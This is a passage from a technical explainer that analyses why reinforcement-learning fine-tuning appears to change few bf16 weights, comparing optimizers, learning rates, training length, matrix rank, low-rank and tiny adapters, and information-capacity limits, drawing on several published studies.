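| SGD steps before the bf16 value changes | about 6 | about 6,100 |
| Adam step at η = 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Adam steps before the bf16 value changes | about 61 | about 67 |

After 300 steps, Adam has visibly changed both weights, while SGD has visibly changed only A. But B hardly affects the objective. Multiplying each weight's gradient by the distance it moves gives the improvement in the objective per step. For SGD this is about 10⁻⁹ from A and 10⁻¹⁵ from B, and for Adam it is 10⁻¹⁰ from A and about 10⁻¹³ from B. In this example, SGD improves the objective faster while visibly changing half as many weights.

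### Similar scores from far fewer changed weights

*Do We Need Adam?*, from the same group as the original sparsity counts, compares the optimizers in full-size models. The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems with GRPO. Besides AdamW and SGD, they tested two optimizers that each keep one of Adam's two running averages. RMSProp scales the step for each weight but uses the current gradient instead of a running average of gradients. SGD with momentum averages the gradients but does not scale the step for each weight.

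| Optimizer | Averages gradients | Scales each weight's step | Unchanged, 8B | Unchanged, 1.7B | Mean score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | yes | yes | 91.30% | 91.09% | 55.6 |
| RMSProp | no | yes | 86.47% | 86.43% | 57.5 |
| SGD with momentum | yes | no | 99.99% | 99.94% | 47.1 |
| SGD | no | no | 99.99% | 99.94% | 55.8 |

The scores are averages over six tests, with responses limited to about 3,000 tokens. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, AdamW averaged 69.5 and SGD averaged 70.0.

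The two optimizers that scale each weight's step changed far more weights than the two that do not, whether or not they averaged the gradients. This suggests that Adam changes so many weights because of its scaling. The five-point difference between RMSProp and AdamW is harder to interpret because the researchers tried RMSProp at learning rates of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ and kept the run that scored better, but ran AdamW only at 10⁻⁶.

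The contrast between SGD and AdamW also appeared with PPO, another RL algorithm, and in a longer run of 500 steps on synthetic tasks. In that run, AdamW left 86.7% of the weights unchanged and SGD left 99.8% unchanged.

SGD's learning rate was 0.1, or 100,000 times AdamW's, but its steps were mostly smaller. For each weight in one run on programming problems, the researchers calculated the learning rate at which SGD's step would match Adam's. For most weights it was between 1 and 10, so at 0.1 SGD moved them 10 to 100 times less than Adam did. SGD's updates may therefore be sparse because SGD concentrates movement in the weights with large gradients, because it moves most weights less at this rate, or both. SGD reached a similar reward at a rate of 1. A count from that run would help separate the two effects, but the paper gives counts only for its main settings.

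The 99.99% figure may also be too high, because the fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ misses some bf16 changes in weights smaller than about 0.002. A typical weight under SGD would have moved at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ over the 270 steps, so many of SGD's changes could fall within the tolerance. More than 5% of the weights were smaller than 0.002 in each of the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined. If just 1% of those weights changed without exceeding the tolerance, the missed changes would outnumber the counted ones by about five to one. The AdamW count misses such changes too, so SGD's update is very probably still sparser.

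The two trained models may still behave differently. SGD scored higher on three of the six tests behind the 8B averages and lower on the other three. The largest gap was 6.7 points on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, which is two of its 30 problems and could easily be chance. The difference was clearer on programming problems with the smaller model, where SGD's score on first attempts averaged 8.7 points higher than AdamW's, even though SGD left 99.94% of the weights unchanged and AdamW left 92.01%.

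*Do We Need Adam?* shows that AdamW can change hundreds of times as many weights as SGD, by this count, with no clear advantage in mathematics. It compares scores and rewards but not the two models' outputs on the same prompts, so it does not show which optimizer changed the model's behaviour more.

### Muon's even steps

Muon is a newer optimizer that balances the update to each weight matrix so that a few directions do not dominate it. Gao and Gao report that its steps are nearly the same size for every weight, and that at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ almost none of these steps change a bf16 value, though they do not give a percentage.

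Muon's updates were scaled so that a typical weight moves by 0.2 times the learning rate, or 2 × 10⁻⁷. Starting from a bf16 number, a step of that size can change only weights smaller than about 0.00006. Adam's average step may be about as small, but its steps vary more from weight to weight, and some are large enough to change weights above that limit.

A very low count per step did not prevent learning. In runs on knights-and-knaves puzzles, the bf16 copy barely changed for the first 20 steps while small changes accumulated in the master weights. By step 150 it solved 90.7% of the test puzzles. The same optimizer with stochastic rounding reached 98.8%, so the delay probably reduced accuracy somewhat.

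### Higher learning rates

Under Adam, a higher learning rate makes every step proportionally larger, so more weights cross the rounding threshold. Gao and Gao calculate that 0.13% of bf16 values would change per step at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.3% to 0.7% at 10⁻⁶. In the models that Miahi and Belilovsky trained at 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 1% changed.

Miahi and Belilovsky also swept the learning rate and concluded that it is the main factor controlling sparsity. The size of PULSE's transfers is indirect evidence for this. They were about 130 times smaller than the full model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and 79 times smaller at 3 × 10⁻⁶ in a separate benchmark. The two setups differed in other ways, but a lower learning rate would be expected to make the transfers smaller.

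*The Path Not Taken* tests this more directly. When the learning rate of RL training was raised so that updates previously too small for bf16 would become visible, the sparsity largely disappeared. This agrees with the 32-bit counts, in which nearly every weight changed. The passage describing the test gives no learning rates, counts or scores, so we can't tell from it how quickly sparsity falls as the learning rate rises, or whether the model still learned well.

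RL developers have little room to raise the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky found that training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and Gao and Gao saw two mathematics runs collapse when they tried 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. At the rates that keep RL stable, most single-step weight changes are too small to show up in bf16, so high sparsity is partly a side effect of keeping training stable.

PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward, so a single run allows a comparison between the critic and the language model. *Do We Need Adam?* reports a PPO run on Qwen3-8B in which AdamW changed about 12% of the language model's weights and 61% of the critic's. The paper lists a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for the critic, ten times the language model's. The critic also learns by fitting predictions to known values, which resembles supervised training, so the learning rate may explain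 only part of the difference.

### Longer training

How far extra steps move a weight depends on whether they point in the same direction. If every step moves the weight by η in the same direction, T steps move it by Tη. If the directions are random, the steps partly cancel and the typical net movement is √T × η. Most weights should fall between these two cases.

The table applies both formulas to a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. For each net movement, it lists the magnitude below which a weight would visibly change, assuming a threshold of |w|/256.

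| Steps | Net movement, same direction | Changes weights up to | Net movement, random directions | Changes weights up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.013 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.002 |
| 300 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.077 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.004 |
| 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 0.77 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.014 |

The models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined have median weights of 0.010 to 0.018. With weights of that size, 300 steps in random directions would leave most weights unchanged, and 3,000 would change roughly half of them. If the steps were in a constant direction, either run would change nearly every weight.

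Checkpoints from a single run are the best test of how training length affects sparsity, because they share the same learning rate, data and algorithm. In *Do We Need Adam?*, sparsity fell during training under AdamW but hardly changed under SGD. *The Path Not Taken* also finds that the share of changed weights grew across checkpoints at steps 240, 720 and 1,200.

Comparisons between separate runs are less clean. *The Path Not Taken* gives counts for five RL models that different developers trained from the same starting point, DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

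| Model after RL | Training data | Algorithm | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | mathematics | GRPO | 53.8% |
| Archer-Code | code | GRPO | 52.5% |
| DeepCoder | code | GRPO | 45.5% |
| ProRL | mixed | GRPO | 38.4% |
| ProRL-v2 | mixed | Reinforcement++ | 36.3% |

The ProRL project trained for more than 3,000 steps, and its two models have the lowest sparsity. Longer training should lower sparsity, but the ProRL models also learned from a broader mixture of data, including logic puzzles and instruction following, and ProRL-v2 used a different algorithm. Even the three models trained on mathematics or code alone differ by eight points. We therefore cannot tell how much of the 17.5-point gap between DeepScaleR and ProRL-v2 came from training length.

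### Comparing RL and SFT with the same settings

RL typically uses lower learning rates than SFT, which may explain some of the difference in how sparse their updates are. A fair comparison would train the same model with both methods, at the same learning rate and for the same number of optimizer steps, and count the bf16 values that changed.

*The Path Not Taken* reports on two models that started from Qwen3-14B-Base and reached similar performance in mathematics. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while RL left 68.3%. Since performance was similar, the gap isn't simply because one model improved more at mathematics, but differences in learning rate or step count could still explain part of it.

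*Do We Need Adam?* compares SFT and GRPO under matched settings. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with each method, using AdamW, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and the same batch size, and examined both runs at step 50. They report the state of the optimizer rather than the number of changed weights, but their measurements suggest what a count might show.

The cosine similarity between each new gradient and Adam's running average of earlier gradients was 0.997 for SFT and −0.007 for RL. A value of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. If this held for every weight throughout training, SFT's steps would add up, while RL's would mostly cancel.

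According to the table of net movements, 50 steps in the same direction would visibly change weights of magnitude up to about 0.013, compared with about 0.002 for random directions. If the weights resemble those in the models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, this corresponds to about 40% to 60% of the weights for SFT and 5% to 10% for RL. A large gap between SFT and RL could therefore remain even with identical learning rates and step counts.

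This estimate is much weaker evidence than an actual count. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the weights with the largest gradients, so a few of those could produce the 0.997 even if the gradients of ordinary weights were noisy. But ordinary weights largely determine the count, because Adam moves them by similar amounts despite their smaller gradients. The measurements also come from a single step of each run. They make it plausible that SFT changes more weights than RL under matched settings, but they don't show how many more.

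### The case for a real bias in where updates land

Rounding and low learning rates could produce sparse updates even if RL changed all weights by similar amounts, but *The Path Not Taken* argues that RL consistently changes some parts of a pretrained model more than others. On its account, rounding only makes this pattern visible by hiding the smaller changes.

A central argument is that master weights let small steps add up, so a weight that never changes visibly must have received updates that were especially small or that cancelled out. The researchers conclude that precision alone cannot explain the sparsity, and they propose a theory with three stages, which they call gates:

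1. **A limit on each step.** RL learns from the model's own responses, and common algorithms limit how much one update can change their probabilities. This keeps the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, small at each step.
2. **Model geometry.** Pretraining has left the model more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. According to the theory, RL's limited steps go mainly in the less sensitive directions and avoid the principal ones, which contribute most to the weight matrices.
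3. **Precision.** Rounding hides the small updates outside the preferred regions, so an uneven update looks like a sparse one.

The mathematics behind the first stage starts from an approximation. If a step Δ changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most K, then for small steps

½ ΔᵀFΔ ≤ K.

The Fisher matrix F describes how strongly a small weight change in each direction affects the output distribution. If this sensitivity is at least μ in every direction of the update, the total size of the update is at most √(2K/μ). The second stage uses this limit to show that the update can only slightly change a matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions. The update can also rotate the leading directions only slightly when their singular values are well separated from the rest.

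Several observations support the theory. Across five RL runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict. The overlap here is the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. In one block of the model, it averaged about 0.58 over seven weight matrices, against 0.43 by chance. The excess appeared in every matrix:

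| Weight matrix | Overlap between runs | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, query | 0.580 | 0.430 |
| Attention, key | 0.580 | 0.413 |
| Attention, value | 0.597 | 0.467 |
| Attention, output | 0.552 | 0.373 |
| Feed-forward, down | 0.585 | 0.453 |
| Feed-forward, up | 0.578 | 0.443 |
| Feed-forward, gate | 0.575 | 0.437 |

The shared changes also formed stripes along particular rows or columns of the attention matrices. Similar stripes appeared in models from other families, and within a run, the rows and columns with the most changes stayed mostly the same from early in training. SFT altered the singular values and leading directions of the weight matrices much more than RL did, including in the two 14-billion-weight models with similar math performance.

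The researchers tested the theory by training only the weights selected by a mask. They computed a low-rank approximation of each matrix and called the weights with its largest entries principal weights. Training only the top half of these gave the slowest progress of the masks they tried. A mask that favoured non-principal and small weights, covering about 70% of the model, closely followed full training and reached comparable accuracy. In another experiment, they rewrote two layers without changing the model's function, and the overlap in those layers fell to chance.

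### How much weight size could explain

The mathematical limits show that small updates preserve a matrix's main structure. They depend only on the size of the update, so a small random update to the same matrix would satisfy them too. They therefore do not establish that RL's updates tend toward particular directions, and these updates may preserve the main structure simply because they are small. A comparison with SFT or random updates of equal size would test whether direction matters as well.

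The size of the weights is a second alternative explanation. *The Path Not Taken* reports that RL's visible changes fall on small weights more often than chance. Principal weights tend to be large, so they must move further before their bf16 values change. Rounding would therefore make RL appear to avoid principal weights even if the optimizer moved them as far as the others. It could also slow a run that trains only principal weights, because the responses come from a bf16 copy that takes longer to change. Repeating the mask experiment entirely in 32 bits would remove this complication.

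A simple calculation shows how much overlap weight size could produce by itself. Let q be the probability that a particular weight visibly changes in one run. For two independent runs, the expected overlap over a large number of weights is

overlap = E[q²] / (2E[q] − E[q²]),

where E is the average over all weights. A chance overlap of 0.43 corresponds to about 60% of the weights changing. If q is 0.6 for every weight, the formula gives 0.36 / (1.2 − 0.36) ≈ 0.43, as it should.

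Now suppose that small weights are more likely to change, but that the two runs have nothing else in common. Let the weights be normally distributed, and let their net movements in each run also be normally distributed, independent of weight size and of the other run. A weight changes when its movement exceeds |w|/256, and we set the typical movement so that 60% of the weights change in each run. Then E[q²], the expected share of weights that change in both runs, is about 0.424, and the overlap is 0.424 / (1.2 − 0.424) ≈ 0.55.

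On these assumptions, weight size alone raises the overlap from 0.43 to 0.55, about four fifths of the way to the observed 0.58. The assumption about weights is reasonable. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Miahi and Belilovsky found a median magnitude of 0.0177 and a mean magnitude of 0.0218, close to the 0.0209 expected from a normal distribution with the same median magnitude.

The calculated overlap depends more on the assumption about how far weights move. If every weight moved by the same distance, the smallest 60% of weights would change in every run and the overlap would be 1. If the distances varied much more than under a normal distribution, the overlap would be closer to 0.43. The calculation therefore shows only that weight size could explain most of the excess overlap.

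The result of rewriting two layers is ambiguous in the same way, because the rewriting also changes which weights are small. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as geometry. *The Path Not Taken* treats the distribution of weight sizes as part of the model's geometry, and in that sense the pretrained model clearly influences where visible changes appear. But this influence could come entirely from the rounding threshold, even if RL doesn't tend to move some weights further than others.

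The stripes are harder to explain by weight size alone. They could appear if some rows and columns contain unusually small weights, or if RL gives them larger or more consistent updates. Comparing the net movement of the striped rows and columns with that of the others in the 32-bit master weights would distinguish the two explanations, because this movement does not depend on the bf16 threshold.

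## Why matrix rank and adapter size do not measure the change in behaviour

Counting changed weights treats each weight separately. Researchers also describe updates by their rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows or columns in the update matrix, or by adapter size, which is the number of parameters training could adjust. A low rank or a small adapter does not show that the change in behaviour is small or simple. Both restrict how the weights can change, but neither limits how far the model's outputs can move.

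### Rank and effective rank

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. A matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns turns an input vector x of d_in numbers into an output vector Wx of d_out numbers. If Δ is the update to this one matrix, the tuned layer computes

(W + Δ)x = Wx + Δx.

The singular value decomposition splits any Δ into a sum of simple pieces:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece multiplies the component of x along an input direction vᵢ by a number σᵢ, called a singular value, and adds the result along an output direction uᵢ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The rank of Δ is the number of pieces with nonzero singular values. It cannot exceed the smaller of d_in and d_out.

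Plain rank counts every piece equally, however weak. Effective rank leaves out the weakest ones. It is the smallest k for which

σ₁² + … + σₖ² ≥ 0.99 × (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

with the singular values in descending order. The sum on the right, the matrix's squared size, also equals the sum of the squares of all its entries. The 99% is a convention, and another share would give another number.

Plain rank and effective rank can differ greatly. Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 update has one singular value of 100 and 999 singular values of 0.1. Its plain rank is 1,000, the maximum, but its effective rank is 1 because the component with the largest singular value accounts for 99.9% of the update's squared size.

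### Sparse updates with full rank, dense updates with rank one

Rank and sparsity are largely independent. The identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has only n non-zero entries out of n², but its rank is n. A matrix filled with ones has no zero entries at all, but its rank is 1, because every row is the same. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with 8 billion weights, the possibilities look like this:

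| Update | Entries unchanged | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A single non-zero entry | 99.999994% | 1 |
| Identity matrix | 99.98% | 4,096 |
| All ones | 0% | 1 |
| Independent random numbers | 0% | 4,096, almost certainly |

Sparsity limits rank only when the update is extremely sparse, because a matrix's rank cannot exceed its number of non-zero entries. For a square matrix of this size, this happens when more than 99.97% of the entries are zero.

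### How rounding creates rank

Rounding to bf16 can raise the rank of an update as well as its sparsity. Take these base weights and add 0.0001 to every one of them:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

The update is dense and has rank one, since both of its rows are (0.0001, 0.0001). Near 0.5, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.0039 apart, so adding 0.0001 leaves the two large weights at the same bf16 value. Near 0.001 the spacing is about 0.0000076, and the two small weights move up by 13 spacings, or about 0.000099. Anyone who subtracts the stored weights therefore sees this update:

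| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.000099 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0.000099 |

Half of the matrix's entries are zero, and its rank is two. Its effective rank is also two, because its two singular values are equal and both are needed to reach 99%.

The same thing can happen in a large matrix. The stored update equals the true update plus a matrix of rounding errors. Each error depends on where a weight lies between two bf16 numbers, so the error matrix is rarely low-rank. A low-rank change to the master weights could therefore produce a stored update of nearly full rank. Rounding can also lower the rank. If all four weights in the example had been 0.5, the stored update would have been zero.

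### The ranks researchers have measured

Mukherjee and colleagues computed the rank of each matrix's update in four RL-tuned models and averaged it as a percentage of the maximum:

| Model | Method | Mean rank of the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B | DPO | 99.8% |
| Eurus 7B | PRIME | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 99.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | KTO | 99.2% |

These figures show that the stored updates, though sparse, are not low-rank. But we'd expect nearly full rank from almost any scattered pattern of non-zero entries. A random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a fifth of its entries non-zero has about 800 of them in each row and is almost certain to have full rank. The models are in bf16, so rounding may also account for some of the rank.

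*Do We Need Adam?* reports effective rank at the 99% level, averaged over matrices. In Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics, effective rank was 88.48% of the maximum under AdamW and 26.11% under SGD, although the two models had almost the same mean test score. The gap was similar in Qwen3-1.7B, where AdamW and SGD gave 87.79% and 24.30% on mathematics, and 87.87% and 23.58% on programming. The gap was smaller in a Llama model.

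These figures are not directly comparable with those of Mukherjee and colleagues, so they don't show that AdamW's updates have a slightly lower rank than earlier RL updates. Mukherjee and colleagues report plain rank, which includes the weak pieces that effective rank discards. They also state no cutoff below which they treat a singular value as zero, and computed singular values are rarely exactly zero. The same update could score 99.5% on plain rank and 88% on effective rank.

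A better comparison for AdamW's 88.48% is the effective rank of a matrix of pure noise. According to random matrix theory, a large square matrix of independent random numbers has an effective rank of about 77% of the maximum. If one side is three or four times as long as the other, the effective rank is between 95% and 97%. Each layer of Qwen3-8B has seven large matrices, two square and five oblong, so the average for noise across the seven is about 90%.

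The singular values of AdamW's update are therefore about as spread out as those of noise, so a high effective rank is no evidence that the model learned thousands of separate things. The similarity does not prove that the update is noise, since a useful update might have a similar spread. Adam is especially likely to produce noise of this kind because it enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients are tiny and keep changing sign.

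The low effective rank of SGD's updates may partly follow from their sparsity. The paper reports that about 0.01% of the weights in Qwen3-8B changed. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is about 1,700 entries, which would limit the rank to about 41% of the maximum. But in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.06% of the weights changed, which is enough for full rank in a square matrix, and the effective rank was still only 24%. Something else must keep the effective rank low in that model, such as a few very large changes or changes that share the same rows and columns.

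### Low-rank adapters

Instead of measuring rank after training, developers can fix it in advance. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it:

W′ = W + ΔW, with ΔW = BA.

B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns, so ΔW has rank r at most. Developers usually also multiply BA by a constant, which does not affect the rank. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged base model. The number of trainable numbers in the adapter is

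r × (d_in + d_out).

A rank-1 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W has 8,192 trained numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. After training, a developer can add the product of the adapter's two matrices, BA, to W and discard the adapter. Each entry of BA is bᵢ × aⱼ, where bᵢ is a number from B and aⱼ is a number from A. It is zero only if bᵢ or aⱼ is zero, so the 8,192 trained numbers normally change all 16.8 million weights. If the developer stores the merged weights in bf16, rounding will remove some of the changes, and the stored update may have a much higher rank than 1.

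A LoRA update can have few trainable parameters, low rank and almost no sparsity, whereas an ordinary RL update has many trainable parameters, nearly full rank and high sparsity in bf16. Someone who takes each of these measures as a sign of simplicity would call both updates simple, the LoRA update because of its low rank and few parameters, and the RL update because of its sparsity.

### Rank-one adapters in reinforcement learning

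*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, tested how small an adapter can be before learning suffers. It varied the rank from 1 to 512, tried a range of learning rates for each setting, and compared the results with full fine-tuning.

For RL, the researchers trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH set, with a reward for correct answers. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data includes material that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds. Rank-one adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, as far as the researchers could tell given the noise in RL. The article plots these results but does not list the scores.

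In larger runs with Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 harder problems, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning had almost identical learning curves. Their results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions were also similar. Both kinds of training led to longer responses in which the model went back over its steps and checked its work.

A rank-one adapter can produce about the same improvement as an update with no limit on its rank, so rank does not measure how much a model has learned.

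In supervised training, LoRA again matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but with more data the low-rank adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank. Rank can therefore limit how much a model learns from a large dataset.

An adapter's size does not reliably predict how well it learns. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, adapters on the attention matrices learned less well than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, even though they had twice the rank (256 versus 128) and slightly more trainable parameters (about 0.25 billion versus 0.24 billion).

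An adapter's starting point also matters. *The Path Not Taken* tested RL with PiSSA, a form of LoRA that trains a matrix's strongest directions. PiSSA had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA, and pushing the update along those directions, for instance by raising the learning rate, often made training collapse.

### The capacity argument

Thinking Machines expected rank-one adapters to work in RL because RL provides little information per response. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, however long the response is. In supervised training, a demonstration of 1,000 tokens can carry about 1,000 bits, because language models typically have a loss of about one bit per token.

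The argument can be made more exact. For one sampled response, the gradient is

G = S × Adv.

S is the direction in weight space that would make the response more likely. Adv is the advantage, the amount by which the response's reward exceeds a baseline such as the average for that problem. Because the model samples the response from its own distribution, S provides no new information about which answers the reward favours, so an optimizer cannot extract more information about the reward from G than Adv contains. If Adv has B possible values, this is at most log₂B bits.

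In the MATH experiment, the researchers trained the model on about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each. At one bit per response, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter for the model has about 3 million trainable parameters, and earlier work estimates that networks can store about two bits per parameter. At one bit per response, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training supplied at most 5.3 million bits, from 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question. Thinking Machines predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that training, but did not test this.

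These are upper limits. If a model already solves 95% of the problems, each reward carries about 0.29 bits on average, and a model that never earns a reward learns nothing. The limit applies to algorithms that learn from one reward per response, but not necessarily to all RL.

The limit covers only information about the reward. The update also contains randomness from sampling, because S depends on which responses the model sampled. A fully trained model could therefore have billions of changed 32-bit values and an update of nearly full rank even if the rewards had supplied only 320,000 bits. This is another reason not to treat high rank as a sign of complex learning.

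### Thirteen trainable numbers

Ordinary LoRA cannot go below rank one, which still means millions of numbers in a model with 8 billion weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method called TinyLoRA that can go down to a single number. It computes

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V contain the strongest directions of the original matrix and their singular values. Morris and colleagues used the two strongest directions, so the update to each matrix has rank two at most. P₁, P₂ and so on are small, fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only v₁, v₂ and so on. Each v sets the strength of a fixed pattern of weight changes. Many matrices share the same v values, which further reduces the number of trained parameters.

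In the headline result, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on GSM8K with GRPO solved 91% of the test problems with 13 trainable parameters and 95% with 120. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes in bf16, but merging them into the model would, before rounding, change nearly all of the more than six billion weights in its large matrices.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. In the paper's text, the untrained model scores 76%, which makes the gain 15 percentage points. In the main results table, which takes its baselines from another study, the same model scores 88.2% before training and 91.8% after training 13 numbers on harder problems, a gain of 3.6 points. That table also lists 76.0% for the 3-billion-weight version. Different prompts or scoring could explain the discrepancy, but until someone resolves it, the 15-point gain is uncertain.

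The discrepancy also makes it unclear whether SFT with 13 parameters improved the model, because its score of 83% is 7 points above one baseline and 5 points below the other. With either baseline, RL did better than SFT at the same adapter size. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs a larger adapter because it trains the model to imitate every detail of a demonstration, including those that don't matter to the answer.

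Harder tests measure the gain more clearly. The same model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trainable numbers, and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of training on ten models from four families, with a simpler way of sharing the numbers between matrices. It too found that, on Qwen2.5 models, TinyLoRA kept most of the gain from full fine-tuning.

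### Small adapters with wide effects

A single rank-one piece can affect everything a model writes. With ΔW = baᵀ, where b and a are vectors, the layer computes

W′x = Wx + b(a·x).

The adapter adds the vector b, scaled by a·x, to the layer's output. If a·x is about the same for every input, the output shifts by about the same vector every time. Suppose a shift in this direction already makes the base model's later layers produce long, worked solutions instead of short answers. The adapter then changes the style of every response, and perhaps the accuracy of many, even though it encodes no mathematical knowledge.

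To explain their result, Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may already have the knowledge needed for the problems, so only its style has to change, for example towards longer responses. They found longer responses and higher rewards in runs with more trainable parameters, but did not test whether length alone accounts for the gain.

If small adapters work by drawing on what the base model can already do, their effect should vary from model to model. The benchmark averages fit this. The last column gives the share of the gain from full fine-tuning that the adapter recovered:

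| Model | Trainable numbers | Before | After | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 196 | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 196 | 37.2 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |

With 196 trainable numbers, one model with 7 billion weights recovered 87% of the gain from full fine-tuning and another recovered 29%. These percentages are rough because two of the six benchmarks have only a few dozen problems and the full fine-tuning figures come from a different study. Morris and colleagues also found that, on GSM8K, a Llama model barely improved with fewer than five trainable numbers, while a Qwen model gained about five points with one trainable number. They note that the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems.

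Even with the same base model and adapter, the result depends on how training chooses the values of the trainable parameters. Kulkarni and colleagues compared GRPO with Bayesian optimization, which tries a set of values, scores it on a batch of problems and uses the scores so far to choose the next set. Both methods used the same adapters with the same random matrices, and the Bayesian search covered the range that GRPO could have reached. With two trainable parameters on Qwen2.5-7B, Bayesian optimization scored 4.9 points higher than GRPO on GSM8K and 4.8 points higher on MATH-500, averaged over sampled responses. The number of trainable parameters and the limit on rank were the same in both cases, so these cannot explain the difference.

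### High-rank updates with little effect

A high rank does not imply a large change in behaviour, because neither rank nor effective rank depends on the update's overall scale. Multiplying an update by one millionth leaves its rank unchanged, because non-zero singular values stay non-zero. It also leaves the effective rank unchanged, because every squared singular value shrinks by the same factor. An update can therefore have the maximum rank on both measures and still be too small to noticeably change any output.

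A larger high-rank update may also do little if it acts on directions that the model hardly uses. Suppose the inputs x to a layer of width 4,096 always lie in a 3,000-dimensional subspace. An update Δ of rank 1,096 could then act only on the remaining dimensions, and Δx would be zero for every input that occurs. Real inputs are not confined to a subspace in this way, but they are much stronger in some directions than in others. The parts of an update that act on the weak directions add to its rank but change the output very little.

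Rank does limit how an update can change a single layer's output. A rank-one update can shift that output along only one direction, while a full-rank update can shift it along any direction. But a language model has hundreds of weight matrices with non-linear steps between them, and a shift along one direction in an early layer can affect every later layer in a way that depends on the input.

### What a small adapter does limit

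A small adapter does limit how much information training can add to the frozen model. Thirteen bf16 numbers contain 13 × 16 = 208 bits, so they can specify at most 2²⁰⁸ different models. Anyone who has the base model, the fixed random matrices and the rules for combining them needs only those 208 bits to reconstruct the tuned model exactly.

This limit is much tighter than the one from the capacity argument. The GSM8K run used about 7,500 problems, with four responses to each and three passes through the data, which makes about 90,000 responses and up to 90,000 bits from rewards. The model scored 91% even though nearly all of that information must have been redundant, irrelevant or lost.

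The limit holds only if the random matrices do not depend on the training data, and any choice the researchers made by looking at results adds information. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each adapter size and kept the best, which adds about three bits. The limit depends on the number format as well as the number of parameters, so 13 numbers in 32-bit format can hold 416 bits. For larger adapters, the limit is too loose to be of much use. A rank-one adapter with 3 million bf16 numbers could hold 48 million bits, 150 times what the rewards in the MATH experiment could have supplied.

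Limiting the information in an update also does not limit how much it changes behaviour. The instruction "Think step by step" takes 144 bits in ordinary text encoding, fewer than the 208 bits in the 13-number adapter, yet it can change every answer a model gives because the model can already follow it. Similarly, the adapter's change can be described in at most 208 bits given the base model, but this does not limit how many outputs change or by how much.

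The limit applies only to the model that contains the adapter. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored about five points higher on average than the version with 13 trainable numbers, so the two models compute different functions, and 208 bits may not be enough to describe the change made by full fine-tuning. Even when the scores match, as with rank-one adapters in RL, the two models may behave differently outside the test.

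## How rewriting the same network changes the count

Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. A reparameterization is a rule T that turns one such set into another, so that for every input x

f(x; T(θ)) = f(x; θ).

The toy network could compute 6x with two different pairs of weights. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, can compute the same function with many more sets of weights. A number that describes how fine-tuning changes behaviour should be the same for any two before-and-after pairs of models that match in behaviour, but the count of changed weights can differ between them.

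### Three exact rewritings of a transformer

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, a feed-forward layer turns its input x into

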